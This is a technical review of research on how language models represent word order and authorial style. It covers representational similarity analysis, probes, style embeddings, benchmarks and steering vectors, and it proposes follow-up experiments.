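Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by the distances between their sentence vectors. The vectors can't be compared number by number, because they have different lengths and their entries have no shared meaning. For each model, RSA computes the distance between the vectors of every pair of sentences. It then ranks the pairs by distance and correlates the two models' rankings. With the invented sentences "The dog bit the man", "The cat scratched the boy" and "The bank raised its rates", each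 model would have three pairs to rank.

| Pair | Distance in model A | Rank in A | Distance in model B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Dog and bank | 0.70 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Cat and bank | 0.80 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |

The two animal sentences are closest together in both models, but the models differ in which of the two is further from the bank sentence. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the rankings were identical.

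Wu and Khosla define the distance as one minus the correlation between two sentence vectors. A sentence vector is the average of the token vectors in the second-to-last layer. Their panel has 16 models:

- eight encoders, namely BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, MiniLM, ALBERT, DeBERTaV3 and ELECTRA
- eight decoders, namely GPT-2 in two sizes, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion, Llama-2 with 7 billion and Mistral with 7 billion.

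For the shuffling test, a language model wrote 750 sentences of 18 to 35 words and a paraphrase of each, and a second language model checked them. The table gives the average RSA over pairs of models, where one model in each pair always received the intact sentences.

| What the other model received | RSA |
|---|---|
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order, without punctuation | 0.22 |
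| Only the content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing a text changes its words and often its grammar but keeps its meaning, and it reduces the agreement between models almost not at all. Scrambling the text keeps every word but cuts the agreement by more than half, and removing the function words as well hardly changes it further. Wu and Khosla infer that the words alone can't fully explain why models agree, and that the organisation models share is sensitive to sentence structure and to the meaning that words have in combination.

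Two other measures, which fit a mapping from one model's vectors to the other's, ranked the four conditions the same way, though the drops for scrambled text were smaller.

This experiment has the same weakness as testing a classifier on shuffled text after training it on intact text, because only one of the two models gets disordered input. In a further experiment, Wu and Khosla addressed this by giving both models the same input, using 750 sentences written by people. Agreement was highest for natural sentences, compared with 0.38 for lists of shuffled content words and 0.34 for "jabberwocky", which keeps the grammar but replaces the content words with made-up ones. For shuffled lists of made-up words, which have neither meaning nor grammar, agreement was still 0.31.

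Two models agree much better when both receive word lists than when only one does (0.38 against 0.21), though the size of the gap is uncertain because the sentences differ between the experiments. The gap suggests that the models organise disordered text in a fairly similar way, rather than producing arbitrary vectors, and that this differs from how they organise normal sentences. The agreement of 0.31 for made-up words also means that a good part of the agreement has nothing to do with meaning. That part may come from things like length and spelling.

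### How the effect grows with depth

Scrambling had little effect in the first layer. Scrambled sentences matched intact ones nearly as closely as intact ones matched each other, and more closely than paraphrases did. Paraphrases overtook scrambled sentences within the early layers. They moved closer to the intact sentences with depth, while scrambled sentences fell further behind through the middle of the network.

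Embeddings don't depend on word order, so before the first layer the average over a sentence is essentially a bag of words. Some models add position vectors to the embeddings, but these have the same average for every order of the same tokens. A paraphrase uses different words, so its average is different. With each further layer, word order can affect the average more. Hessel and Schofield's measures showed the same trend, as did the probes for "chef" and "onion".

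### The dimension of shuffled text

Another way to describe the effect across layers is by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2. One can estimate this dimension from the ratio of a point's distances to its further and nearer neighbours. In d dimensions, a sphere's radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) to contain twice as many points. That factor is 2 when d is 1 but only 1.07 when d is 10, so a ratio closer to 1 indicates a higher dimension.

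Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors, one from each 20-token sequence, in five decoders with about 7 billion parameters. For intact text, the dimension peaked clearly, usually between layers 6 and 20 of 32. Probes began to perform fairly well at syntactic and semantic tasks around the same layers. The peak disappeared for shuffled text, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that it depends on meaningful linguistic processing.

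Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found the reverse. Shuffling raised the peak, and when they shuffled smaller and smaller blocks of an example text, the peak rose further with each step. But their points were the 1,024 tokens of a single text, so they measured how much tokens within a text differ from each other, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured how much sequences do. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, which may keep their cloud of points simpler.

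Another problem with attributing the missing peak to word order is that Cheng and colleagues shuffled each whole corpus before cutting it into sequences. Each shuffled sequence therefore contained 20 words from unrelated texts rather than the words of one passage in a new order, so it had lost its topic as well as its grammar.

The choice of measure can also reverse the pattern. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that, in trained models, intrinsic dimension varied a lot between layers for coherent text but little for shuffled text. A simpler measure that counts only straight directions showed the opposite. Dimension is therefore a poor guide to whether shuffling removes something a model needs, but it does confirm that the middle layers process the two kinds of text differently.

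### Swapped roles and changed negation

Scrambling changes many things at once, so Wu and Khosla also made smaller changes that leave a sentence grammatical. One model received the original and the other an altered version. They used 750 pairs for each of four kinds of change.

| Change | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on whom | The president advised the doctor. | The doctor advised the president. |
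| Negation | Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel. | The same sentence with "a person" in place of "nobody" |
| Embedded clause | … which athlete the team had recruited. | … which team the athlete had joined. |
| Order of events | The boy kicked the ball. The ball rolled away. | The same two sentences in reverse order |

Changing the negation lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. The other three changes barely affected it. The gap for swapped roles was negligible at every layer, while the gap for negation grew through the middle layers.

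The experiment doesn't show that the models fail to represent who did what to whom, even if it shows that they represent negation. To test a change, Wu and Khosla measure the distances in one model from each intact sentence to the altered versions of all the other sentences. They leave out the distance from a sentence to its own altered version, because the corresponding distance in the other model is always zero. The calculation therefore never uses the distance between "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", which would show most directly whether the model distinguishes them.

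Suppose the two sentences are 0.05 apart in some model, and each is about 0.7 from a sentence about a bicycle. Swapping the roles then hardly changes the ranking of distances, and RSA stays the same. Yet the two vectors differ, and a later layer or a probe could use the difference. RSA over varied sentences mostly reflects large differences such as subject matter. Another result from the same study supports this. On web text, the models agreed at about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but at only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which cover half a percent of the sentences. (Looking only at close neighbours narrows the range of distances, which lowers a correlation by itself.)

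In their first experiment, Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and measured how similar each was to its swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer", and to the passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer". In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the swapped sentence was more similar to the original than the passive was, even though the passive has the same meaning. People judged the passive more similar. The models' vectors came from a single token that can draw on the whole sentence, so averaging over tokens can't be the only reason swaps have little effect. The comparison does favour the swapped sentence, which has exactly the original words, while the passive adds "was" and "by". The second experiment showed that some of BERT's attention heads carried role information, so roles seem to be a small part of the overall pattern rather than absent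 from it.

The negation result is harder to interpret because changing "nobody" to "a person" changes the words themselves, while swapping roles changes only their order. Sentences that contain "nobody" may lie close together partly because they share that word, so replacing it could move them apart. However, the embedded-clause example also replaces a word, "recruited" with "joined", and such changes had little effect. Wu and Khosla add that a purely lexical difference should be visible in the first layer and not grow so much afterwards. Replacing "a person" with "somebody" would be a good control, since it changes the words but not the logic.

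Swapping the roles in a sentence and fully scrambling it both keep the words (apart from punctuation) and change who did what, but the swap barely affects RSA, while scrambling cuts it by more than half. Most of the drop under scrambling must therefore come from the other things it destroys, such as phrases, neighbouring words and the normal form of a sentence, rather than from the change in who did what. Negation leaves the word order almost intact, yet it can reduce RSA as much as a scramble does. The size of the change that scrambling causes in a model's representations is therefore a poor measure of how sensitive they are to meaning.

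All of this applies to English sentences and to fairly small models. No model in the panel has more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Grammar in a model pre-trained on shuffled text

The experiments so far put shuffled text into normally trained models. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues did the reverse, putting normal sentences into the RoBERTa model that Sinha and colleagues had pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words. They tested whether the model's vectors contain the sentences' grammatical structure.

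A dependency tree represents that structure as links between words. "The dog bit the man" has four links. They join "dog" to the first "the", "bit" to "dog", "bit" to "man", and "man" to the second "the". The number of links on the path between two words gives a distance, which is 2 for "dog" and "man" and 4 for the two copies of "the". A structural probe looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(x(i) − x(j))‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

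where x(i) is the model's vector for word i. To turn the result into a tree, the method joins all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length. The score is the share of the true links in that tree.

Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on newspaper sentences. The probes recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT's best layer, and between 76% and 79% from four other models, including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They recovered at most 9.3% from the model with shuffled pre-training, with little difference between layers.

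That is about what guessing would achieve, since a random tree on n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10% for a 20-word sentence. So the probe found no usable trees at any depth. This fits the earlier finding that the same model, before fine-tuning, barely beat chance at choosing between singular and plural verbs.

The score is so low, though, that part of the failure may be technical. Ravishankar and colleagues had shown that a classifier could often identify from such a model's vectors which of two words came first. The vectors should also show which words are articles and which are nouns, so a probe that linked "the" to a nearby noun would beat guessing. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per layer. They also did not include a normally pre-trained RoBERTa, so their comparison with BERT mixes the effect of shuffled pre-training with other differences between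 the models. Running the same probe on a normally pre-trained RoBERTa would settle whether part of the failure is technical.

They also compared types of link. In BERT, the probe was most accurate for fixed expressions, such as "up to" in "up to 40 cookies", and its accuracy generally fell as the distance between the two words grew. In the shuffled model, its accuracy for fixed expressions was among the lowest, and distance had little effect. They suggest that normal models learn the more formulaic links as common word sequences, which shuffling would break up. This is plausible, but nearly all the shuffled model's scores are close to chance, so the ranking of its link types means little.

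The result shows that the grammar in models like BERT comes from word order in their training text and not just from which words share a sentence. It doesn't show that a normal model loses its grammatical knowledge when it is given a shuffled passage, because it concerns what a model learns from shuffled text. After fine-tuning, the model trained on shuffled text still came within a few points of the normal one on many tasks, so a model can reach high accuracy on a task even if pre-training left no syntax tree that a probe can find.

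### Inside the fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL

None of these studies involves authorship. Hicke and Mimno examined the internal values of Flan-T5 XL after fine-tuning it to name authors and genres. It was the only one of their models they could examine this way, because the compressed version of Llama-3 didn't give access to the values they needed. They used three methods, all on text in its normal order.

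The first was Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for an outcome. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the words of a passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Dickens a probability of 10% with "Sowerberry" and "upstairs" both hidden, 60% with only "Sowerberry" visible, 20% with only "upstairs" visible, and 66% with both visible. Adding "Sowerberry" first raises the probability by 50 points and adding it second raises it by 46, so its Shapley value is the average, 48. The value of "upstairs" is 8, and the two values add up to the total gain of 56.

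Hicke and Mimno estimated these values with a faster method based on gradients. Rare words, mostly names, had the highest average values, while the most common words, such as "the" and "of", had the highest totals. They say this doesn't give a clear picture of style. (The appendix seems to have swapped its author and genre lists, since the author list contains Carmilla and Poirot, who come from the genre set.) The method also can't isolate word order, because it divides all the credit among the words even when a phrase matters because of its arrangement.

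The second method used cross-attention, the weights that determine how much Flan-T5's decoder draws on each token of the passage as it produces an answer. Hicke and Mimno compared these weights for each author with those for all the others and listed the tokens that stood out most. Punctuation made up 16% of the distinctive tokens for authors and 12% for genres, while stop words made up 26.5% and 23.7%, respectively. Pronouns were the most frequent kind of stop word in both. "Her" and "she" stood out most for female authors, and "we", "us", "our" and "his" were the only pronouns among the top 50 for male authors.

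For wrong answers, many of the tokens that stood out were capitalized, probably because they were the first words of passages. Hicke and Mimno suggest that the model may attend to the first word when it is uncertain. The pronouns are consistent with their masking experiment, but a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word affected the answer, and a list of words again doesn't show their order.

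The third method comes closest to addressing the question because it tests whether the way authors use their words matters, as well as which words they use.

1. Hicke and Mimno ran the training passages through Flan-T5 XL as it was before fine-tuning. They computed a contextual vector for every word from the last four layers of the encoder.
2. They averaged the vectors for each word within each author's passages, so that Dickens and Woolf each had their own vector for "lamp". Averaging over the authors who used a word gave its normal vector.
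3. To measure how typical an author's language is, they averaged the similarity between the author's vectors and the normal ones over the whole vocabulary. A word that the author never used counted as zero.
4. In a similar way, they measured how closely each author's test passages matched the same author's training passages.

Hicke and Mimno then compared both measures with how accurately the fine-tuned model recognised each of the 27 authors. Accuracy was lower for authors whose language was more typical (a correlation of −0.57) and higher for those whose test passages better matched the training passages (0.66). They conclude that contextual word usage helps Flan-T5 XL to tell authors apart.

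They found no significant correlation for genre and suggest that contextual usage may matter less there. But with only five genres, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to reach the usual level of significance, so the lack of a significant result is very weak evidence of a difference between authors and genres.

The results for authors are reasonable support for the use of context, but they don't isolate word order, partly because the first measure also depends on vocabulary. Suppose two authors both have a similarity of 0.9 to the norm for every word they use, but one uses 60% of the vocabulary and the other 40%. Their averages are 0.54 and 0.36, so the second author looks more distinctive even though both use their words in equally typical ways. The authors' vocabularies ranged from 5,152 to 8,189 words.

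The second measure avoids some of this problem, but two thirds of the test passages came from novels that also supplied some of the model's training passages. Passages from the same novel share characters and settings, which could raise both the match between test and training passages and the accuracy.

Context includes the other words in a passage as well as their order. A model's vector for "lamp" will differ between a passage about a dirty staircase and one about a lighthouse, and it would probably still differ if someone shuffled both passages. If an author keeps writing about dim rooms, that subject matter alone would make the vector for "lamp" distinctive in the author's work.

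One could test this by shuffling the same passages, recomputing their vectors and recalculating the two correlations. This would require no training, because the vectors come from the original Flan-T5 XL, which had not been fine-tuned to identify authors. There would therefore be no fine-tuned classifier for the shuffled text to confuse, although the text would still be unlike the model's pre-training data. If the correlations stayed near −0.57 and 0.66, the words that authors use together would be enough to explain them. If they became much weaker, word order would be a more plausible source of the difference between Dickens's "lamp" and Woolf's.

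## Whether models represent style apart from content

The claim that a language model represents an author's style can mean three things, each stricter than the one before.

- The style is readable. A probe can recover it from the model's internal values.
- The model uses it. Changing those values would change what the model answers or writes.
- It is independent of content. The pattern persists when the author changes the subject, and it is missing when another author writes about the same subject.

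Suppose a probe can identify Dickens as the author of a sentence from *Bleak House* using a model's activations. If erasing the pattern the probe detects stops the model from answering "Charles Dickens", the model was using that pattern. But the pattern might still represent subject matter, such as fog and lawyers. To show that it represents style, researchers would have to find it in Dickens's travel writing too, and not in another novelist's account of a foggy London court.

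A probe can detect a pattern that the model doesn't use. For example, two internal values might always rise together in sentences by Dickens, while the model's answer depends on only one of them. A probe would work equally well on either, but setting the unused one to zero wouldn't change the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about the features of sparse autoencoders, where a strong association between a feature and a behaviour doesn't imply that altering the feature has a large effect.

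A drop in performance on shuffled text shows at most that a model used something that shuffling disrupts. It does not show that what the model used was independent of content, because shuffling damages a sentence's meaning as well as its style.

### How style embeddings learn

Most attempts to separate style from content use style embeddings. A style embedding is one vector for a whole text, not for a single token. The model that produces it learns to give similar vectors to texts in a similar style, whatever they are about.

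No one has a large collection of texts labeled for every aspect of style, so researchers usually rely on authorship instead. They assume that two texts by the same author are more similar in style than two texts by different authors. In contrastive learning, the model adjusts its vectors to bring same-author pairs together and push different-author pairs apart. But people tend to keep to their own subjects. If one person writes about gardening and another about football, a model can tell them apart by topic alone.

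Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to remove this shortcut. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 210,000 triples of Reddit posts, each with an anchor post, another post by the same author and a post by somebody else. In one version of the training data, the post by somebody else came from the same conversation as the anchor, so it was usually on the same topic. In another, it came from anywhere on Reddit. They then tested how often each model picked the post by the anchor's author.

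| Training | Other author's test post from anywhere | Other author's test post from the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Without topic control | 77% | 59% |
| With posts from the same conversation | 70% | 68% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model without topic control looked better when topic helped, but it lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing when topic didn't help.

They also tested whether the models match sentences by style or by content. For example, a model compares an informal sentence with two others, an informal sentence about something else and a formal paraphrase of the first. The original RoBERTa's vector for the first sentence was closer to that of the sentence in the same style only 5% of the time. Their best model, later known as CISR, reached 42%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The test is hard because the paraphrase usually shares many words with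 the first sentence. Nearly all the improvement came on formality and complexity. On contractions such as "didn't", the model chose by style 4% of the time.

When they sorted posts into clusters by their vectors, the clearest patterns were small habits of typing: leaving off the final full stop, writing "i" for "I", using curly apostrophes. Shuffling whole words would leave the last two of these habits intact. (Wegmann and colleagues add that such habits are also the easiest to notice by hand, so the vectors may well contain subtler ones.)

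Choosing posts from the same conversation doesn't always control for content. If one person writes "my husband" and another "my wife", those words alone suggest two different authors. The training data also contains triples in which the topic reveals which two posts share an author. *STYLEDISTANCE* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which the two posts by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while the third asks about an Android version.

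### A training triple with the same content

To control for content, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 style features. The sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but one has the feature and the other lacks it or has less of it. Human annotators agreed with the labels 92% of the time. Combining sentences from different pairs gave about 320,000 triples. One of them, slightly shortened here, is used to teach the difference between active and passive voice.

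| Role | Sentence | Voice | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | I adored the Dolce & Gabbana mauve leather creation | active | fashion |
| Positive | I observed the impact rising temperatures had on tropical diseases | active | disease |
| Negative | The Dolce & Gabbana mauve leather creation was adored by me | passive | fashion |

An embedding of meaning would place the anchor next to the negative. Training does the opposite, by reducing the triplet loss

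L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

where f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the vectors of the anchor, the positive and the negative. Suppose the squared distances are 0.9 to the positive and 0.2 to the negative before training. The loss is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If training changes the distances to 0.3 and 0.6, the expression inside the brackets is negative and the loss is zero. The 0.1 is a margin, so the positive has to be closer than the negative by at least that much.

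In half of the triples, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, as in this example. In the other half, the negative's content differs from the anchor's, so that the model also learns to compare texts on unrelated subjects.

When style and content conflicted, the original RoBERTa matched texts by style 5% of the time, averaged over five features, and the model from Wegmann and colleagues did so 22% of the time. A model trained only on GPT-4's triples scored 31%, and one trained on both these and the Reddit triples scored 29%. The 22% is lower than the 42% in the earlier study mainly because formality and complexity made up 89% of the earlier test, while this average counts all five features equally. Content therefore still outweighs style in all four models' embeddings.

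This training doesn't require a model to use word order, because it can detect the passive and most of the other features, such as contractions, articles and emojis, from counts of words or characters. It would be easy to write triples that do require word order. For example, the anchor could be "Seldom had she cried", the positive "Never had he felt so cold" and the negative "She had seldom cried". Apart from capitals, the anchor and the negative contain the same words, so an embedding that ignores word order gives them the same vector. The distance between them is then zero, and the loss can't fall below 0.1.

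### Masking the content and paraphrasing the style

In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested what the LUAR embedding relied on. LUAR dates from 2021 and was trained only on authorship. Given a set of texts by one author, it ranks other sets by similarity, and its score is the mean reciprocal rank of the right author. If the right author comes first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53.

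The first experiments removed content from the training texts. One version masked all nouns, and a stronger one also masked main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, hiding nearly half of the words. The model trained without nouns did about as well on unmasked text as one trained on everything, and the stronger masking lowered the scores only modestly. For a model trained on fan fiction, where over a third of the nouns are names, masking only the names improved the scores on fan fiction, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews.

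A large drop could have come from the mismatch between training and test texts, so a small drop is more informative here, as it is in a shuffling test without retraining. The small drops are good evidence that an embedding can identify authors without learning from their subject matter. But the ordinary LUAR had access to the nouns and may still use them.

Their other experiment used a model based on GPT-2 to paraphrase the query texts, changing their style but not their content. The researchers kept the half of each query whose paraphrases best preserved the meaning. For comparison, they ran the same test on SBERT, an embedding designed to capture meaning.

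| Texts | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | Share lost | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 57% | 0.203 | 0.167 | 18% |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 90% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 40% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 91% | 0.165 | 0.069 | 58% |

LUAR started well ahead of SBERT but was no better on any of the three after paraphrasing, so its advantage must have come from something that paraphrasing changes. That probably includes a good deal of style. But the paraphraser also has its own style, which could mislead LUAR, and the paraphraser changes word choice and word order together.

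Wang and colleagues then compared versions of LUAR trained on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million authors. Paraphrasing lowered their Reddit scores by 0.169, 0.237 and 0.261, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that the versions trained on more authors identify authors better partly because they are more sensitive to style. But the starting scores also differed, and each version lost about 90% of its starting score, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that those trained on more authors rely more on style.

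### The position in 2026

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, June 2026) introduced the Style Text Embedding Benchmark, which compares 40 models on 96 datasets covering five kinds of task.

- Pair classification asks whether two texts share a label, usually the same author.
- Clustering groups texts by author, genre or other labels.
- Authorship retrieval finds more texts by the writer of a given text.
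- Order alignment gives the model a formal and an informal sentence, for example, and asks it to put a second pair in the matching order. A distractor variant adds a sentence that shares the content of one of the others but not its style.
- Probing predicts features such as the number of adjectives from the vector.

The table shows some of the results, scored out of 100. In verification, a form of pair classification, the model decides whether two passages have the same author, and guessing would score 50. Topic helps in the easy set but not in the hard one.

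| Model | Retrieval | Order alignment with distractor | Verification, easy | Verification, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (best version at retrieval) | 77.6 | 19.8 | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| STAR | 67.0 | 23.9 | 88.4 | 58.3 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 62.2 |
| CISR | 45.9 | 33.8 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 63.2 | 24.2 | 77.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 28.8 | 26.3 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| Function-word counts | 43.1 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 52.3 |

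LUAR and STAR, which were trained on authorship without controlling for topic, do best when an author's subjects can help. When topic doesn't help, the best models are StyleDistance, which Patel and colleagues trained on both kinds of triple, and CISR. STAR scores 30 points lower on the hard set than on the easy one. So success at identifying authors is a poor guide to whether a model has separated style from content, for Flan-T5 XL as much as for embeddings.

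The distractor score isn't a pure measure of style either. GPT-2 XL beats LUAR on it, although it can barely distinguish authors. A model can avoid the distractor because its vectors contain little information about content, even if they also contain little about style. StyleDistance also had an advantage, because its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets used to test content-independence. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

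Some models do well without any training in style. DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT, comes close to the specialised models in several columns of the results table, and the base version of RoBERTa is the best model at probing. Features of style can evidently be read from ordinary language models. Embeddings designed for meaning do worse. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading one, scores 34.7 overall, against 50.8 for LUAR.

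The benchmark covers no model above 8 billion parameters. In a separate trial with Amazon reviews, GPT-5.2 ranked 100 candidate authors and put the right one first for 59% of the queries, compared with 83% for LUAR. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.2 was prompted to disregard topic, while LUAR could use it.

No task in the benchmark isolates word order. All 46 features in the probing task are counts of things like syllables, punctuation marks and verbs, and shuffling a text doesn't change these counts. The closest thing to a test of word order is a set of seven sentence pairs in one of the order alignment datasets, in which a prepositional phrase moves from the end of the sentence to the start. By comparison, there are about 7,000 pairs for changes to the future tense. An embedding could therefore do well on the benchmark without representing anything about how authors arrange their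 words.

### Literary style and changes of subject

Most of these datasets come from the internet, but *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used literary texts. It started with 96 short texts by Stéphane Tufféry that all describe the same bus journey in different styles. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash each rewrote every text in the manner of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, which gave 864 imitations on the same topic. The researchers ran these and 288 original excerpts by the three novelists through 13 general-purpose embedding models.

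They measured how widely the vectors spread around their average, and correlated differences in spread with differences in features such as sentence length, letter frequencies and the number of names. The correlations were statistically significant but weak. The strongest in the original novels, 0.21 for names in Yourcenar, accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The correlations were generally weaker in the imitations but didn't disappear. The abstract says that embeddings capture authorial style "reliably", but the conclusion's description of their sensitivity as "moderate-to-weak" fits the numbers better.

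Because the imitations all retell the same journey, differences in topic are less likely to explain their results than those from the original novels. But names gave the strongest correlation for the imitations of both Proust and Céline, and names are at least partly content, since a model might imitate Proust simply by adding a character such as a duchess.

Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, tested independence from content more directly. They modelled each of 2,669 Reddit users from their posts in some forums and tried to identify them in others. The right user was among the eight most likely candidates for 68.4% of the posts, compared with 75.1% when they split the posts at random, so that the same forums could appear in both sets. Most of the information in the embedding about a writer therefore carries over to a different community, although this may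 include the user's favourite subjects.

In a larger set of 40,000 authors, a single cluster of vectors was the best model for only 21%. The others seemed to have two or more regular ways of writing, perhaps for different occasions. If so, there may be no single pattern that represents Dickens's style.

Yadav and colleagues also argue that six style embeddings, including StyleDistance and LUAR, capture overlapping features. For each embedding, they calculated how much of the variation lies along each of 96 directions, and these profiles were highly correlated. This is weak evidence of shared features because a profile doesn't show what the directions mean. Two profiles could match perfectly even if one embedding had 50% of its variation in formality and 30% in sentence length, while the other had 50% in topic and 30% in tense.

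### Style embeddings on shuffled text

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of style embeddings on shuffled text. The closest test is *SenTest* (2023), which shuffled the input of general sentence encoders. Classification accuracy fell significantly but stayed well above chance, and the vectors of shuffled sentences remained similar to those of the originals. That similarity is weak evidence about style, since a sentence and its shuffled version share all their words and therefore much of their content.

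A proper test could use the withheld novels from Hicke and Mimno.

1. Group the sentences of each novel into passages of 16, because a single sentence may be too short. Wang and colleagues maintain that an author's style only becomes apparent with enough text.
2. Remove capitals and punctuation, and make an intact and a shuffled version of every passage.
3. Run both versions through LUAR, CISR and StyleDistance, and attribute each passage to the author of the most similar passages from other novels. Compare intact passages with intact ones and shuffled passages with shuffled ones.
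4. Retrain each embedding on shuffled versions of its own training texts, and repeat the shuffled comparison.
5. Run the same test with single-word counts as a baseline.

The difference between results on intact text and results after retraining on shuffled text would measure how much word-order information each embedding contains. Comparing this difference across embeddings would help separate style from content. If CISR and StyleDistance lost more than LUAR, word order would matter most to the embeddings that depend least on topic. If all three did nearly as well after retraining, the style they capture would lie mostly in word choice.

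### Changing a model's style from inside

Like activation patching, steering tests what a model uses by changing its internal values. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method for styles such as joy. Researchers average a layer's values over texts that have the style and over texts that don't, take the difference, and add it to the layer while the model writes:

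v = average(values with the style) − average(values without it)

h′ = h + αv

where h is the layer's normal value and α sets the strength.

The vector v will contain content if the two groups of texts differ in subject. If one group came from Dickens and the other from Woolf, for example, v would reflect orphans and dinner parties as well as sentence structure. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) deals with this by comparing each abstract by a scientist with a neutral abstract that the model wrote for the same paper, so the difference between the two should be mostly style.

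However, style may not correspond to a single direction. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) builds a separate vector for each aspect of style, such as simple versus complex or figurative versus literal, using paraphrases with the opposite quality. The vectors share a large component, but their smaller remaining parts also carry information about style and oppose each other, so adding the vectors can cancel some of the style. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combines vectors for traits such as childlike writing and frequent similes, and one of its methods first makes them perpendicular so that they don't overlap.

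Successful steering shows that a direction can affect what a model writes. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show that the model relied on it before the intervention, because the added vector may push activations outside their normal range. It also doesn't show that the same direction helps the model recognise an author.

Removing a direction would be a better test for Flan-T5 XL. One could calculate the vector v from passages by Dickens and neutral paraphrases of them, then erase its direction from the layer's value h by computing h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1. One would then check whether the model stops recognising Dickens but still recognises the other 26 authors. Erasing a random direction would serve as a control.

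The same method could test whether a model uses word order, without shuffling any text. The direction v would come from pairs of ordinary sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "said Mrs. Sowerberry" and "Mrs. Sowerberry said". If erasing it made Flan-T5 XL worse at recognising authors in intact passages, the model would be using at least one of their word-order habits to identify them.
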